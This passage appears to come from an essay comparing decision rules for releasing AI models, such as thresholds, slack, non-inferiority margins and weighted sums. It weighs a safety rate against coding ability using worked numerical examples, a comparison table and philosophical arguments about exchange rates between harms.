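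Tercan and Prabhu use a journey to explain the difference between a threshold and slack. A threshold is like saying "I need to get there in 30 minutes", while slack is like accepting a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible one.

Now suppose the baseline is safe on 96% of prompts and solves 50% of coding tasks, and the candidate is safe on 94.5% of prompts. The table shows which model each rule chooses if the candidate solves 80% of the tasks and if it solves 51%.

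| Rule | Candidate solves 80% | Candidate solves 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Baseline | Baseline |
| Absolute threshold of 95% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Absolute threshold of 94% | Candidate | Candidate |
| Two points of slack from the safer model | Candidate | Candidate |
| Constraint of at least 94% | Candidate | Candidate |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 10 | Candidate | Baseline |

The last column shows a weakness of margins. Three of the rules accept a 1.5-point safety loss for a one-point coding gain, because safety differences within the permitted range don't count. The weighted sum rejects this trade, since the safety loss counts as much as 15 coding points. It accepts the same loss for a 30-point coding gain, and would for any *w* below 20. For small losses, a rule with a margin can therefore protect safety less than an ordinary weighted sum does.

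A threshold and a constraint give the same result here, but they differ when no model is safe enough. If the requirement were 97%, neither model would satisfy the constraint, while the threshold rule would select the baseline because it is safer. A release board that uses a threshold therefore needs to decide what to do with a baseline that doesn't meet the requirement.

The effect of slack depends on what counts as attainable. A model that refused every request might be safe on 100% of prompts, and allowing two points of slack from that score would exclude both models in the example. A non-inferiority margin avoids this problem by measuring from an existing baseline. If the baseline stays fixed, the margin works like an absolute threshold, which is 94% in this example. If the baseline moves with each release, the margin allows the cycles and gradual losses described earlier.

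Tercan and Prabhu note that the weights in a weighted sum are hard to choose for things measured in different units, and that some reasonable options never win under any weights. Suppose three models have safe rates of 99%, 95% and 91%, and solve 50%, 65% and 90% of coding tasks. With a weight of *w* = 5 on safety, the safest and least safe models tie at 545, and the middle one scores 540. The safest model wins at any higher *w* and the least safe at any lower *w*, so the middle one never wins, even though a board that wants the best coder with a safe rate of at least 95% would choose that model.

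### A commitment or an exchange rate?

Defenders of a margin can argue that it keeps the most important part of strict priority, which is that no gain elsewhere can justify a safety loss larger than the margin. Some margin also seems unavoidable, since no test can show that the loss is exactly zero.

There is also a moral argument for a firm limit. The people who gain from better coding may not be the people who receive dangerous advice about self-harm, and a weighted sum adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a principle of Hansson's, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A limit in each safety category doesn't guarantee such a system, but it restricts how much one group can lose for another's benefit.

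Critics reply that the margin is a hidden exchange rate between safety and coding. With a two-point margin, a model that is 1.9 points less safe may be released for a trivial coding improvement, while one that is 2.1 points less safe is blocked even if it solves every coding task. It is hard to think of a view about harm that supports both decisions. Huemer would give up strict priority and assign a violation a large but finite weight *W*, so that a violation with probability *p* counts as *p* × *W*. Shakerinava and colleagues write that strict priority suits only goals that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

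Critics are right that a margin accepts small safety losses, unless it exists only to allow for the test's imprecision. In that case, the margin should shrink as the number of prompts grows. With 10,000 prompts per category, a margin of 0.72 points is enough to give an equally safe candidate a 90% chance of passing a single category. A board that keeps a two-point margin with that many prompts is accepting some real losses, and should say what it expects in return.

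A board could weigh small safety losses against coding gains and still keep a firm limit. For example, it could block every safety loss above two points, whatever the coding gain, and require at least ten points of coding gain for each point of safety lost below that. The candidate that solves 80% of tasks would pass, and the one that solves 51% would not. The board would still have to measure the two-point limit from a fixed reference, but splitting a loss between releases wouldn't reduce the total coding gain the developer had to show.
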